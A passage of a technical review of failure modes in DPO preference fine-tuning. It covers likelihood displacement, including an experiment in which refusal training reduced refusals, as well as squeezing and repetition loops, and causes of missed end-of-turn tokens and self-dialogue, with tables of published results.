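For the test, Razin and colleagues scored the pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from many models, and AlpacaFarm, a set of human judgements. From each dataset they took five subsets of 512 pairs, centered on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles of the score. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset and measured how the average log-probability of the preferred responses changed. On UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by this change. Training on the highest-scoring pairs caused severe displacement, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs made the preferred responses more likely.

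They repeated the experiment with edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other. Edit distance did not predict displacement, although earlier work had attributed displacement to pairs with a small edit distance, and the preferred responses became more likely in almost every subset. The inner product of the two final hidden vectors did no better. The experiment did not test relative length separately, so it is unclear how much of the score's success comes from length.

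### Training to refuse, and refusing less

The most worrying result concerns safety training. Razin and colleagues took 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, and used 85% of them for training. The models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already refused most such requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it was marked as preferred. Otherwise, a reward model chose the preferred response.

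Because the models usually refused, both responses were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. One pass of DPO over the data made the models refuse less often, the opposite of its intended effect. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on the held-out prompts. For example, Gemma had written two refusals to a prompt about how a terrorist organization could infiltrate a government agency, but it complied after training.

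Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness over refusal, so the drop in refusals did not come from the trade-off between the two that is often seen in safety training. The origin of the responses cannot explain the drop either, because the models wrote both responses in every pair themselves. Training only on pairs of refusals reduced refusals about as much as training on the full data, but so did training only on pairs of non-refusals, which means the refusal pairs were not the only cause. The training was fairly aggressive, though. Razin and colleagues chose the highest learning rate at which the loss still fell, which was 50 times the rate in their percentile experiment.

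They then compared three remedies. The first kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, using a version of the score that averages the hidden vectors instead of summing them, to avoid favoring particular lengths. The second added an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the preferred response's probability. The third replaced the data with "gold" pairs from SORRY-Bench, each with a refusal and a non-refusal that various models had written and people had labeled.

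All three prevented the drop in refusals, and filtering raised the refusal rate more than the SFT term did, even though Razin and colleagues had tuned the strength of that term to give the most refusals. The preferred responses' average log-probability tells a different story:

| Training | Change for Gemma-2B-IT | Change for Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
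| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 |

With filtering, the preferred refusals still became far less likely, yet the models refused more often, so the lost probability must have gone largely to other refusals. This is the study's clearest evidence that displacement can occur without harm. Compared with filtering, the SFT term did much more to keep the preferred responses probable, but less for the behavior the training was meant to improve.

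The filtering result comes from only about 18 pairs, or 5% of the training set. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the refusal rate fell again when more was kept. A comparison with 18 random pairs would have shown how much of the protection came from training on less data, although less training could hardly explain a rise in refusals. The gold pairs are also an imperfect comparison, because the model was trained on them at a fifth of the learning rate.

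In this setting, the filter mostly recovered information already in the judge's labels. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have low scores, while pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have high ones. A developer with such labels could drop the second group without computing CHES scores. CHES would be more useful where developers have no labels for the differences that matter.

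### Where the probability goes in longer responses

The theorem identifies which single tokens gain probability. A similar formula exists for whole responses, but the signs of its coefficients depend on the response, and Razin and colleagues say it is difficult to describe in general which responses will gain or whether the shift will be benign. They chose refusals for their main experiment partly because a judge can easily sort the outputs into good and bad.

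*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) argues more simply that when the preferred and rejected responses both lose probability, most of it goes to the next most likely response. The argument relies partly on the fact that probabilities must add up to one. This fixes the total gain of all other responses but not how they share it, so the conclusion needs a further assumption about the update. The two accounts are partly compatible. The single-token theorem concerns log-probabilities, and a token's gain in plain probability is its log-probability gain multiplied by its current probability. Among tokens that align equally well with the difference, the most likely one therefore gains the most probability. A less likely token with a better-aligned vector can still gain more, as "Yes" does in the invented example.

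Razin and colleagues derive one way that the spillover between pairs suggested by *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* can occur with single tokens. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never" for one prompt, and "Yes" is preferred to "Sure" for another. Training on the second pair will usually lower the probability of "No" at the first prompt if the model gives "Yes" a higher probability than "Sure" there. This happens even though the pairs don't contradict each other, because hidden vectors for different prompts tend to point in similar directions, so an update at one prompt carries over to the other.

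These theorems assume that training can move each hidden vector independently. In a real network, shared weights produce all the hidden vectors, so moving one moves many others. The theorems also describe the direction of change at a single moment, not over a whole training run. Razin and colleagues defend the simplification on the grounds that the score derived from it made correct predictions in real networks. Those networks had at most 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues do not claim that catastrophic displacement is universal, and they take DPO's record of improving general-purpose models as a sign that displacement is often benign.

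### Later tests of filtering

Later work confirms that similar pairs are common. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an UltraFeedback example in which the preferred response is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the rejected one is the same sentence without "the protagonist" and "a". With Llama 3-8B, the gradients for the two responses had a positive inner product in 71.4% of test pairs. Under the condition for gradient entanglement, a positive inner product is not enough to make the preferred response less likely. After DPO, the average log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses had both fallen on the test data.

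It is less clear whether developers should remove such pairs from ordinary training data. Razin and colleagues left open whether filtering by CHES helps with general instruction following. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a simpler measure, the gap between the ratings of a pair's two responses. They split UltraFeedback into three groups by this gap and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The smaller the gap, the worse the model did on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

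They still argue for keeping the difficult pairs (those with the smallest gaps). Their method trains on the easy pairs with DPO, then on the preferred responses from the difficult pairs with SFT. On AlpacaEval 2, this raised the length-adjusted win rate from 9.4% with plain DPO to 14.4%, and it also did better than dropping the difficult pairs. But on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder questions, the win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. The gain on AlpacaEval 2 depended on moving only the most difficult tenth or so of the data to SFT. When they moved half, the adjusted win rate was 3.8%, about the same as before any preference training.

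*ComPO* (2025) reports mixed results from removing pairs whose two responses have nearly the same log-probability under the reference model. Training on the filtered data did not always beat training on the full set, though it could help with a strong starting model such as Llama-3-Instruct-8B. The paper acknowledges that this measure is probably too simple and that CHES may separate pairs better. An extended version, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, argues against filtering itself, because a pair can hold useful information even when DPO handles it badly. Its method makes small random changes to the model's output layer, checks which ones make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines those into an update.

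These studies define similarity in different ways, so they don't all test the same idea. Two responses can have equal ratings and nothing else in common, or equal log-probabilities and opposite meanings. Poor results from a filter based on ratings or likelihood are therefore weak evidence against CHES. The benchmarks also measure answer quality, not whether displacement became catastrophic. A filter could protect refusals and still remove some training data that would help a general-purpose model.

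Distinct pairs may also help for a reason unrelated to displacement. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred responses, and much less on the quality of the rejected ones. More contrast within pairs helps largely because the preferred responses in those pairs tend to be better. So if filtering for distinct pairs improves a model's answers, that alone does not show that the filter worked by preventing displacement.

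## Repetition and the effect of penalizing unlikely responses

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) shows in a simple model that penalizing an unlikely output shifts probability to the most likely one. The paper suggests that this squeezing effect could also make language models repeat themselves. The mathematics is sound for a single token, but the evidence linking the effect to visible repetition is weak.

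### One step against an unlikely token

Suppose a model can continue a text with one of four tokens, A to D, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and training penalizes D. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the tokens' scores, from which the softmax function computes the probabilities, by

$$\Delta z_D=-\eta\,(1-p_D),\qquad \Delta z_j=\eta\,p_j\quad\text{for every other token } j$$

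Each other token's score rises in proportion to its probability. With $\eta=1$, A's score rises by 0.80, B's by 0.15 and C's by 0.04, while D's falls by 0.99. The table gives the probabilities after this update and after two others of the same size.

| Update | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | 0.150 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Penalize D | 0.890 | 0.087 | 0.021 | 0.002 |
| Penalize A | 0.743 | 0.198 | 0.047 | 0.011 |
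| Reward C and penalize D | 0.753 | 0.141 | 0.102 | 0.003 |

Penalizing D raises A's probability by 0.09, although nothing rewarded A. D's probability was already close to zero, so about nine-tenths of A's gain comes from B and C. B loses more than two-fifths of its probability, even though it may be a good continuation.

The most likely token always gains probability in this way. The step multiplies A's odds against B by $e^{\eta(p_A-p_B)}$, which is greater than one because A is more likely than B. A's odds against C rise for the same reason, and its odds against D rise even more. Since A gains on every other token, its probability must rise. Whether B and C also gain depends on the starting probabilities. If all four tokens were equally likely, A, B and C would gain equally, but when one token dominates, all the others lose.

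Penalizing A itself has the opposite effect, and B, C and D all gain probability. This is closer to what happens with on-policy data, because responses sampled from a model consist mostly of tokens that it gives high probability.

The last row of the table shows that the argument does not apply at the first token where a preferred and a rejected response differ. Both responses have the same preceding text there, so DPO raises the preferred token's score and lowers the rejected token's score by equal amounts, the terms in $p_j$ cancel, and A loses probability. Squeezing can start only after that token, where the preceding texts differ and no matching reward offsets the penalty. Most positions in long responses fall after that token. Ren and Sutherland's simplified formula for the DPO update omits the terms in $p_j$ on the grounds that they roughly cancel early in training, but these terms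 produce the squeezing.

### Where the probability went

To look for the effect in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models. They used 5,000 preference pairs from Anthropic-HH, a collection of dialogues, and 5,000 from UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of 14 kinds of response. These included the preferred and rejected responses, rewordings of both, answers to other prompts, unrelated English sentences, and the preferred response with its words shuffled.

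During DPO, the probability of preferred responses typically rose slightly and then fell, while that of rejected responses fell faster. The probability of reworded preferred responses also fell more slowly than that of reworded rejected ones, which suggests that the reward and the penalty both spread to similar text. Even unrelated sentences became less likely, and much faster than in SFT at a similar learning rate.

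The missing probability went to the model's most likely tokens. At each position in a preferred response, Ren and Sutherland took the token that the model considered most likely, given the prompt and the response so far. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. SFT had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses themselves by less, from −130 to −90. If the responses were 100 tokens long, the typical top token's probability would have risen from about 32% to 53%.

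This is good evidence that the model's predictions became more concentrated. The theory also predicts a stronger effect after longer SFT, because longer SFT makes predictions more peaked and rejected responses less likely. The likelihood of the tracked responses did fall faster after ten passes of SFT than after one. However, each top token is predicted from the preceding words of the preferred response, not from tokens the model generated itself, so the measurement can't show whether the model loops when it writes freely.

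### From peaked predictions to loops

Ren and Sutherland offer the step from concentration to repetition only as a possible explanation. Their reasoning is that sampling from a more peaked distribution produces repeated phrases more easily. A loop ends when the model happens to pick a token that breaks the pattern, so its length depends heavily on how likely each token is to continue it:

| Probability that each token continues the loop | Chance of 100 more looping tokens |
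|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 90% |

Concentrating probability on the most likely token can therefore turn brief repetitions into loops that run to the length limit, but only if that token continues the loop. If it is the end-of-turn token, the model stops more reliably.

When training penalizes an unlikely token, the most likely token stays the most likely, as A does in the example. Greedy decoding always picks that token, so it would produce the same text before and after such a step. Squeezing alone therefore can't create a loop in greedy text, and in sampled text it can only favor loops that the model's top choices already contained. In a real network, updates made in one context also change predictions in others and could make a different token the most likely, but that is a separate mechanism.

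Direct evidence is scarce. Ren and Sutherland print two examples of degenerate text and report that such outputs became less common with their remedy, but they give no counts. For the phenomenon itself, they cite work by Ari Holtzman and colleagues from 2020, three years before DPO. The summary in the original DPO paper that ended up repeating the word "when" is a clearer case of a penalty leading to a loop. But it is a single output, and it came from unlikelihood training, which lacks DPO's weighting. A proper test would vary only how unlikely the rejected responses are and count loops in freely generated text at several checkpoints.

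### Training on both responses first

If the problem comes from penalizing responses that are already unlikely, using SFT to make the rejected responses more likely before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland tested this on the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model with the Anthropic-HH pairs. They ran SFT on both responses in each pair, followed by ordinary DPO. For the comparison model, they ran SFT on the preferred responses only. Two judge models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, compared the answers to about 1,000 test prompts.

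| Passes of DPO | Win rate of the remedy, judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Win rate of the remedy, judged by Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the model trained on both responses was slightly worse, as expected, because it had also been trained to imitate the weaker answers. After DPO it was better, although its 51.5% win rate with Claude as the judge is too close to even to mean much with 1,000 comparisons. Its predictions were also less concentrated than in the ordinary pipeline, with lower probabilities for the top tokens.

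These win rates provide little evidence about repetition because Ren and Sutherland excluded degenerate responses from the comparison. The remedy also doubled the number of SFT examples, which could have helped for other reasons. After four passes of DPO, the squeezed model from the ordinary pipeline beat its own SFT checkpoint in 67% of comparisons according to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 64% according to Claude, so a model can have concentrated predictions and still give better answers.

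The approach also depends on the rejected responses being reasonable answers, as they mostly are in these datasets. If the rejected responses are unsafe, developers would first have to teach the model to write them and then rely on DPO to undo that training.

### Penalties that help

In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) dispute the idea that penalizing rejected responses mainly does damage. They argue that the effect of one update is a poor guide to the effect of a whole training run, especially when the loss also rewards preferred responses. They split the DPO gradient into its rewarding and penalizing parts and calculated, at each checkpoint, whether each part was moving the model toward or away from the responses that the finished model would give.

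The researchers trained Pythia 2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback. When they tested the Pythia model on held-out prompts from the same dataset, the reward for preferred responses accounted for most of the model's movement toward its final answers. On prompts from a different dataset, the reward and the penalty changed roles during training. The penalty moved the model away from its final answers early on and toward them later.

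When the penalty works against the final answers in the early phase, it could be harming training or usefully restraining it. To find out, Wang and colleagues removed the penalty during that phase, and the win rate fell. They conclude that the penalty acts as a regularizer at this stage, limiting the changes the reward would otherwise make.

They also designed a version of DPO that shifts weight from the reward to the penalty during training, and it beat standard DPO on all the models they tried. This is slightly at odds with the other result, since removing the early penalty did harm but the improved method gave it less weight. The two results are compatible if a weak early penalty works better than a full one or none.

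None of this refutes the squeezing effect. When Wang and colleagues trained models using only penalties, the penalties consistently steered the models toward particular outputs. The study also measured win rates, not repetition, so a penalty could improve the average answer and still occasionally cause repetition.

### Rejected responses that are too easy

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) make a narrower claim about models that describe images in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*. They argue that squeezing is not inherent in preference fine-tuning but comes from an uncontrolled penalty on "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already gives very low probability.

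DPO's own weighting doesn't solve the problem, because it depends only on the margin, which starts at zero for every pair. A rejected response that was nearly impossible from the start therefore receives the same initial weight as any other. The proposed fix multiplies the rejected response's gain by an extra weight:

$$w=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell-\ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is the rejected response's average log-probability per token, $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ is the threshold below which a response counts as too easy, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight drops. With a floor of −3 and $\tau=1$, a rejected response averaging −1 keeps 88% of its weight, while one averaging −6 keeps 5%.

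In an experiment with image captions, ordinary DPO often gave the top token a probability above 80%, compared with 50–60% for the weighted version. The weighted version also scored higher on CIDEr (142.6 against 137.2), which measures agreement with captions written by people.

The paper credits the adaptive weight with most of the improvement, but its comparisons suggest that dropping very easy rejected responses achieves most of the benefit. Replacing the adaptive weight with a constant lowered the CIDEr score only to 141.5. Training on every rejected response, including the easiest, lowered it to 137.4, which was worse than skipping the preference stage (140.7). This supports the claim that very easy rejected responses do harm.

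Removing the modified SFT stage that comes before DPO also lowered performance by about five points. Ordinary SFT sharply concentrated the model's predictions even though it doesn't directly penalize any response, so peaked predictions alone don't prove that DPO caused squeezing. Because short captions leave little room for loops, the study can't show whether easy negatives cause repetition. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* also reports that a softer penalty on the rejected response markedly reduces squeezing.

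### Using preference pairs against repetition

Preference fine-tuning can also reduce repetition when the rejected responses are loops. In *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, Kutalev and Markoff (2024) applied DPO to two models, with 7 and 29 billion parameters, that sometimes repeated themselves in loops. They searched their archive for looping responses and paired each with a response to the same prompt that didn't loop.

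They counted a response as repetitive if it contained a string of more than 20 characters at least seven times, or a string of more than 100 characters at least twice in a row. A response that repeated itself until it filled the model's context counted as a cycle. They tested the models on prompts known to provoke these faults.

| Model | Cycles before DPO | Cycles after DPO | Repetitions before DPO | Repetitions after DPO |
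|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2.19% | 0.42% | 11.7% | 3.55% |
| 29 billion parameters | 9.41% | 2.42% | 20.43% | 8.71% |

The choice of pairs probably mattered. Of about 40,000 pairs, Kutalev and Markoff kept roughly 7,000 for the smaller model and 6,000 for the larger. They required both responses to have low perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is per token under the model. They set the threshold at the level that 95% of the model's own responses stayed below. This filter removed rejected responses that were unlikely under the model, and penalizing those is harmful according to the squeezing account.

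The study did not include a model trained by SFT on the clean responses alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from penalizing loops and how much from imitating good answers.

### The byte-level model

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, converted Qwen3.8-27B to read and write single bytes instead of ordinary tokens. Before any preference training, 46% of the converted model's answers to its test prompts contained a repeated sequence of eight units, compared with 6% for a commercial model.

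Generating text byte by byte makes loops more stable. Writing one Chinese character takes three steps, most of them nearly certain, so a random choice has fewer chances to break a loop. Standard penalties on recently used tokens didn't help, because almost every common byte appears within a few steps. Instructions in the prompt didn't help either.

The team sampled 61,600 responses from the model, of which 11.9% were bad, meaning that they repeated themselves heavily or ran into the length cap. They paired clean samples with bad ones and trained with a length-normalized DPO loss that also rewarded the preferred response's probability directly. The results after 140 steps on 4,460 pairs were mixed:

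| Measure | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Bad samples | 11.9% | 7.7% |
| Accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems | 97.7% | 80.7% |
| Mean output length in tokens | 1,198 | 3,681 |

GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The longer outputs are surprising because the preferred response was the shorter one in 99% of pairs. One possible reason is that the accuracy test used greedy decoding, where byte-level models are especially prone to continuing too long, while the count of bad samples used random sampling. Some of the added length could be looping that didn't appear in the sampled responses, but average lengths alone can't confirm this.

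A round of SFT on the model's own shortest correct solutions before DPO brought accuracy back to 92.7%. A later round cut bad samples to 0.2%, but mostly because the model had nearly stopped reasoning. Of 252 answers with a reasoning section, 211 had fewer than 60 characters of reasoning. The pairing rule had chosen the shortest clean answer as the preferred response, which favored answers without reasoning. The team then changed the rule so that paired responses had similar lengths, reasoned in the same language and, as far as possible, differed only in whether they had the fault.

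A run on just 218 preference pairs increased repetition, but it is weak evidence for squeezing because the model failed to learn the preference. After 28 steps, it ranked only 37.5% of pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. By contrast, SFT with 200 clean long contexts reduced repetition on one long Chinese task from 20% to zero, although the 20% figure came from only ten samples. Zhang, Tong and colleagues have deleted the weights from these preference experiments, so nobody can examine the models further.

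### Why the same method can cure and cause loops

Once a model has repeated a phrase several times, the next repetition is usually its most likely continuation, like token A in the four-token example. The example suggests that penalizing a loop the model wrote itself moves probability from the repetition to the alternatives, including tokens that would end the loop. It also suggests that penalizing text the model would hardly ever write, like token D, raises the probability of the most likely token. This would make loops more likely wherever that token continues one.

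The same formula shows why the penalty can be weak and have side effects. It changes a token's score by $1-p$, which is almost nothing when $p$ is close to one, so it has little direct effect deep inside a loop. For example, if a looping token has a probability of 0.999 and there is only one alternative, a unit step barely changes either probability. If both tokens start at 0.5, the same step cuts the penalized token's probability to 0.27.

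The penalty acts most strongly where the model was undecided. This is useful at the point where the loop began. But the DPO loss penalizes every token of a rejected response, so the penalty also affects ordinary word choices and calculation steps earlier in the response, where nothing had gone wrong. This could explain some of the byte-level model's lost accuracy in mathematics, though nobody has tested it.

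## Faulty endings and models that write the user's turn

A chat model that doesn't stop at the end of its reply may repeat its closing line, or write the user's next message and then answer it. Some developers have traced faulty endings to preference fine-tuning, but ordinary mistakes in preparing the data can cause the same problems.

### How a chat model stops

A language model receives a conversation as one string of tokens. A chat template is the fixed layout that turns separate messages into that string. Clay (2024), in *mistral sft trainer cannot generate eos token*, describes a common template, ChatML. Each message begins with a special token and a role header that labels it as system, user or assistant, and ends with an end-of-turn token.

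To get an answer, the software gives the model the conversation so far, followed by the assistant's header. The model then adds one token at a time. The software compares each new token with a list of stop tokens and halts only when it finds a match or reaches a length limit.

Suppose the model has written "The capital of Australia is Canberra." and gives the end-of-turn token a probability of 0.98. In one response out of 50, it will pick something else. There are two common ways to continue from there:

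- **Closing text.** The model adds an offer of further help, which brings it to another natural stopping point. If it misses that one too, the offer is now part of the context and easy to copy, so the model may repeat it.
- **The user's turn.** In the conversations used for training, a finished answer usually comes just before a user message. The model may therefore write a user header and a plausible question. An assistant's answer normally follows a question, so it writes that as well.

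The software can also cause self-dialogue even when the model ends its turn correctly. If the stop list contains the wrong token, generation continues past the end-of-turn token, and the most likely continuation is a user message. Chat windows usually hide special tokens, so a developer has to check the raw output to see whether the model produced the end-of-turn token.

### Llama 3 and the masking of formatting tokens

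While training Llama 3, its 2024 family of open models, Meta found that including formatting tokens in the DPO loss could make the model repeat text at the end of a response or stop abruptly. These tokens were the role headers and the tokens that end a message or turn.

Their remedy was to mask the formatting tokens in both responses, leaving those tokens' log-probabilities out of the loss. This is easy to do because the DPO margin is a sum over tokens. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same property to leave out common tokens.

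Meta hypothesized that tokens shared by both responses create a conflict, since DPO trains the model to make them more likely in one response and less likely in the other. The developers also added a loss term that rewards the preferred response's probability, partly to preserve formatting. Their account is a credible observation from a large project, but they published no failure rates and no comparison between runs with and without the mask, so it doesn't show how much the masking helped.

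### When the gradients cancel

If the text before a token is identical in both members of a pair, the two opposite pushes on that token cancel exactly and do no harm. The assistant's header at the start of a response follows the same prompt in both members, so masking it changes nothing.

The end-of-turn token is different because it follows the whole response. Let $p^+$ be its probability after the preferred response and $p^-$ its probability after the rejected one. Consider a simplified model in which only the end-of-turn token's vector changes, and the hidden vectors at the two endings have length one and inner product $s$. A DPO step then changes the token's score at the end of the preferred response by an amount proportional to

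$$(1-p^+)-s\,(1-p^-)$$

The first term is the reward, and the second is the part of the penalty that carries over from the rejected response. The table uses $s=0.9$. Its last column gives the change in the middle of a response, where the hidden vector has an inner product of 0.5 with each of the other two vectors.

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Change at the end of the preferred response | Change in the middle of a response |
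|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | +0.01 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | +0.16 | +0.08 |

In the second row, the model already gave stopping a higher probability after the preferred response, so the penalty outweighs the reward and stopping becomes less likely even after a good answer. In the third row, the end-of-turn token becomes more likely everywhere, including mid-response, where it would cut the text short. Meta's two faults could therefore come from the same imbalance in opposite directions. Conflict alone isn't enough to cause either fault, since the pushes nearly cancel in the first row.

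As with whole responses, lowering the probability of the rejected ending can widen the margin far more than raising the probability of the preferred one. If the end-of-turn token has a probability of 0.95 after both responses, raising it to 1 after the preferred response adds only 0.05 to the margin, while lowering it to 0.006 after the rejected response adds about 5. DPO can thus widen the margin by training the model not to stop after a bad answer, and the model may then also fail to stop after good answers that look similar.

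Abrupt endings can have other causes. *REFA* (2024) argues that a model trained mostly on short examples can learn to end early as a shortcut, and proposes a loss term that raises or lowers the end token's probability.

### A direct measurement

The best evidence that preference training can make a model worse at stopping comes from Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to play a therapist in Chinese conversations with autistic children. After SFT, they used DPO to keep it from agreeing with a child's false statements. In the 912 preference pairs, the preferred replies averaged only 16 characters and the rejected ones 13, and the two replies in a pair often shared much of their text.

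The researchers gave each model a conversation and a complete reference reply, then measured the probability of the end token. This probability was substantially lower after DPO than after SFT. They also let the models continue for 16 more tokens, always choosing the most likely one. The DPO model's end-token probability typically stayed below the SFT model's. In one example, the DPO model corrected a child who said that excavators have wings, but then asked "What type of machine is it?" many times.

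Lai and colleagues also varied how much the tokens shared by both replies counted in the loss:

| Training | Weight of shared tokens in the preferred reply | Weight in the rejected reply | Mean output length in tokens | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | – | 9.5 | 0.98% |
| Ordinary DPO | 1 | 1 | 17.8 | 4.13% |
| Less reward for shared tokens | 0.5 | 1 | 17.2 | 5.28% |
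| Less of both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 11.0 | 1.41% |
| Shared tokens masked | 0 | 0 | 9.3 | 0.45% |
| Less penalty for shared tokens | 1 | 0.5 | 7.8 | 0.33% |

Repetition was worst when shared tokens received more penalty than reward, and lowest when the reverse was true. This fits the idea that an imbalance causes the repetition. Masking the shared tokens removed the excess repetition without weakening the intended effect, since 87.9% of replies avoided agreeing with the child, compared with 86.8% under ordinary DPO.

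The experiment doesn't isolate the end token, though. The shared tokens included ordinary words, and Lai and colleagues don't specify whether the end token was among those they reweighted. The variants also changed the weight of the tokens that differed. And SimPO, a related method that normalizes for length and masks nothing, had a repetition rate of only 0.36%, so masking is not the only way to avoid the problem. (SimPO was also less effective at preventing agreement, at 77.5%.)

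Masking may not be enough in other kinds of training. *SimpleOPD* (2026) describes on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities on text the student generated. Outputs grew longer during training, and many never produced an end token. Masking the end-of-turn token and the token that closes the reasoning section made training more stable, but the share of responses that hit the length limit still rose sharply later. Distillation has no rejected responses, so a conflict between paired responses can't explain this failure.

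### Formatting failures in Ling

*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on Ant Group's Ling models, describes responses that were poorly organized and did not always follow formatting instructions. The developers noticed this during preference training and added a second DPO stage using pairs with identical reasoning but different formatting.

In this stage, the developers masked everything except the formatting, the reverse of what Meta did, because the rejected responses contained valid reasoning that they didn't want to penalize. The two approaches are compatible, because each team kept only the tokens that carried the preference it wanted to teach.

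The extra stage improved scores on all seven reported benchmarks, which required answers in specific formats:

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | DPO with the formatting stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GaoKao | 51.7 | 57.1 | 63.7 |
| CN Middle School 24 | 59.4 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| MATH | 79.0 | 80.2 | 80.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.3 | 43.4 | 44.9 |

The report attributes the gains to fewer formatting penalties, but it doesn't count formatting errors at each stage. The first DPO stage raised most scores, so the benchmarks don't show that this stage caused the formatting problems. The report doesn't mention missed endings or self-dialogue.

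### Documented self-dialogue

Published examples of self-dialogue after preference training are rare. The clearest are in *Overcoming State Inertia* (Liao, 2025), a paper on making models follow a user's latest statement when it contradicts an earlier one. Liao trained Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, using a modified DPO loss and an attention mechanism changed to give older turns less weight.

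Without the attention change, the model often failed to stop. When asked how many apples remain after someone with three eats one, it answered correctly, then wrote a "User" label and began the question again. After saying who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, it added a "Human" label and started another question. It answered a greeting by repeating "I'm Phi". With the full method, the model ended its answers properly in the examples.

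These examples show that self-dialogue can occur after preference training, but not that DPO generally causes it. Liao gives no failure rates or matching outputs from the original model or standard DPO. The rejected responses were also unusual, because many came from the user's earlier messages. The labels the model wrote were ordinary words, and Liao describes one as a leaked artifact of the training template, so the data format may have contributed.

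Models that have had no preference training can also write the user's turn. *Bootstrapping LLM-based Task-Oriented Dialogue Agents via Self-Talk* (2024) reports that models prompted to play one side of a conversation tended to write the whole dialogue.

### Ordinary faults with the same symptoms

Training software adds padding tokens to short sequences so that all sequences in a batch have the same length, and it ignores those tokens in the loss. Many developers reuse the end token as padding, so the software may ignore the real end token too. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, warn that models trained this way often continue without stopping. With a separate padding token, their models learned to end their summaries. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) avoids reusing the end token for the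 same reason.

During SFT, this mistake removes the signal that teaches the model to stop. During DPO, it would have much the same effect as Meta's deliberate masking and would do less harm if the model had already learned to stop.

**Missing end tokens.** The developer vwxyzjn, in *Learning to generate EOS tokens*, found that Hugging Face's SFT software might not add an end token to each example. (The same account hosts the code for the study by Huang and colleagues, so the two reports are not fully independent.)

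Individual users describe similar problems. After Clay fine-tuned a Mistral model, it did not produce its end-of-turn token in any test. In *GPT2 finetuned with eos token will never yield eos token during generation*, a forum user traced endless output to masked padding. These case reports can help identify possible causes but not estimate how common they are. Both concern models with no preference training.

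In another case report, which does involve DPO, a developer trained a small T5 model to label sentences with a single letter. The model did this correctly after SFT, but after DPO it wrote strings such as "a a a a a a", and the problem got worse with more training. That points to the preference stage, but the default learning rate in the developer's script was 50 times the one Meta used for Llama 3, and the developer didn't measure the end token's probability.

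**Truncated responses.** Training software cuts responses that exceed a length limit, which can remove their end tokens. Hugging Face's DPO code includes a test that checks that a response cut to one token has no end token. DPO penalizes the end token when only the preferred response is cut, because the token then remains only in the rejected response, and rewards it when only the rejected response is cut. *InSPO* (2025) suggests leaving end tokens out of the sum when the two responses are truncated differently.

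Reinforcement learning has a related problem, because a reward model may give unpredictable scores to unfinished answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends scoring only answers that reach an end token and penalizing the rest.

**Wrong templates or masks.** Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* says its DPO software automatically applies the chat template to data stored as conversations. Developers who supply plain text have to format it themselves, and if their format differs from the one used after training, the model can learn the wrong way to end its turn. The loss may also include text the model didn't write, if that text isn't masked out. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns about this for the output of search engines and other tools. The same reasoning applies to user messages, because a model trained to predict them learns to write the user's turn.

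### Telling the causes apart

The most useful test compares the end-of-turn token's probability at the true end of complete responses before and after preference training. Developers need to use the same responses and the correct chat template both times.

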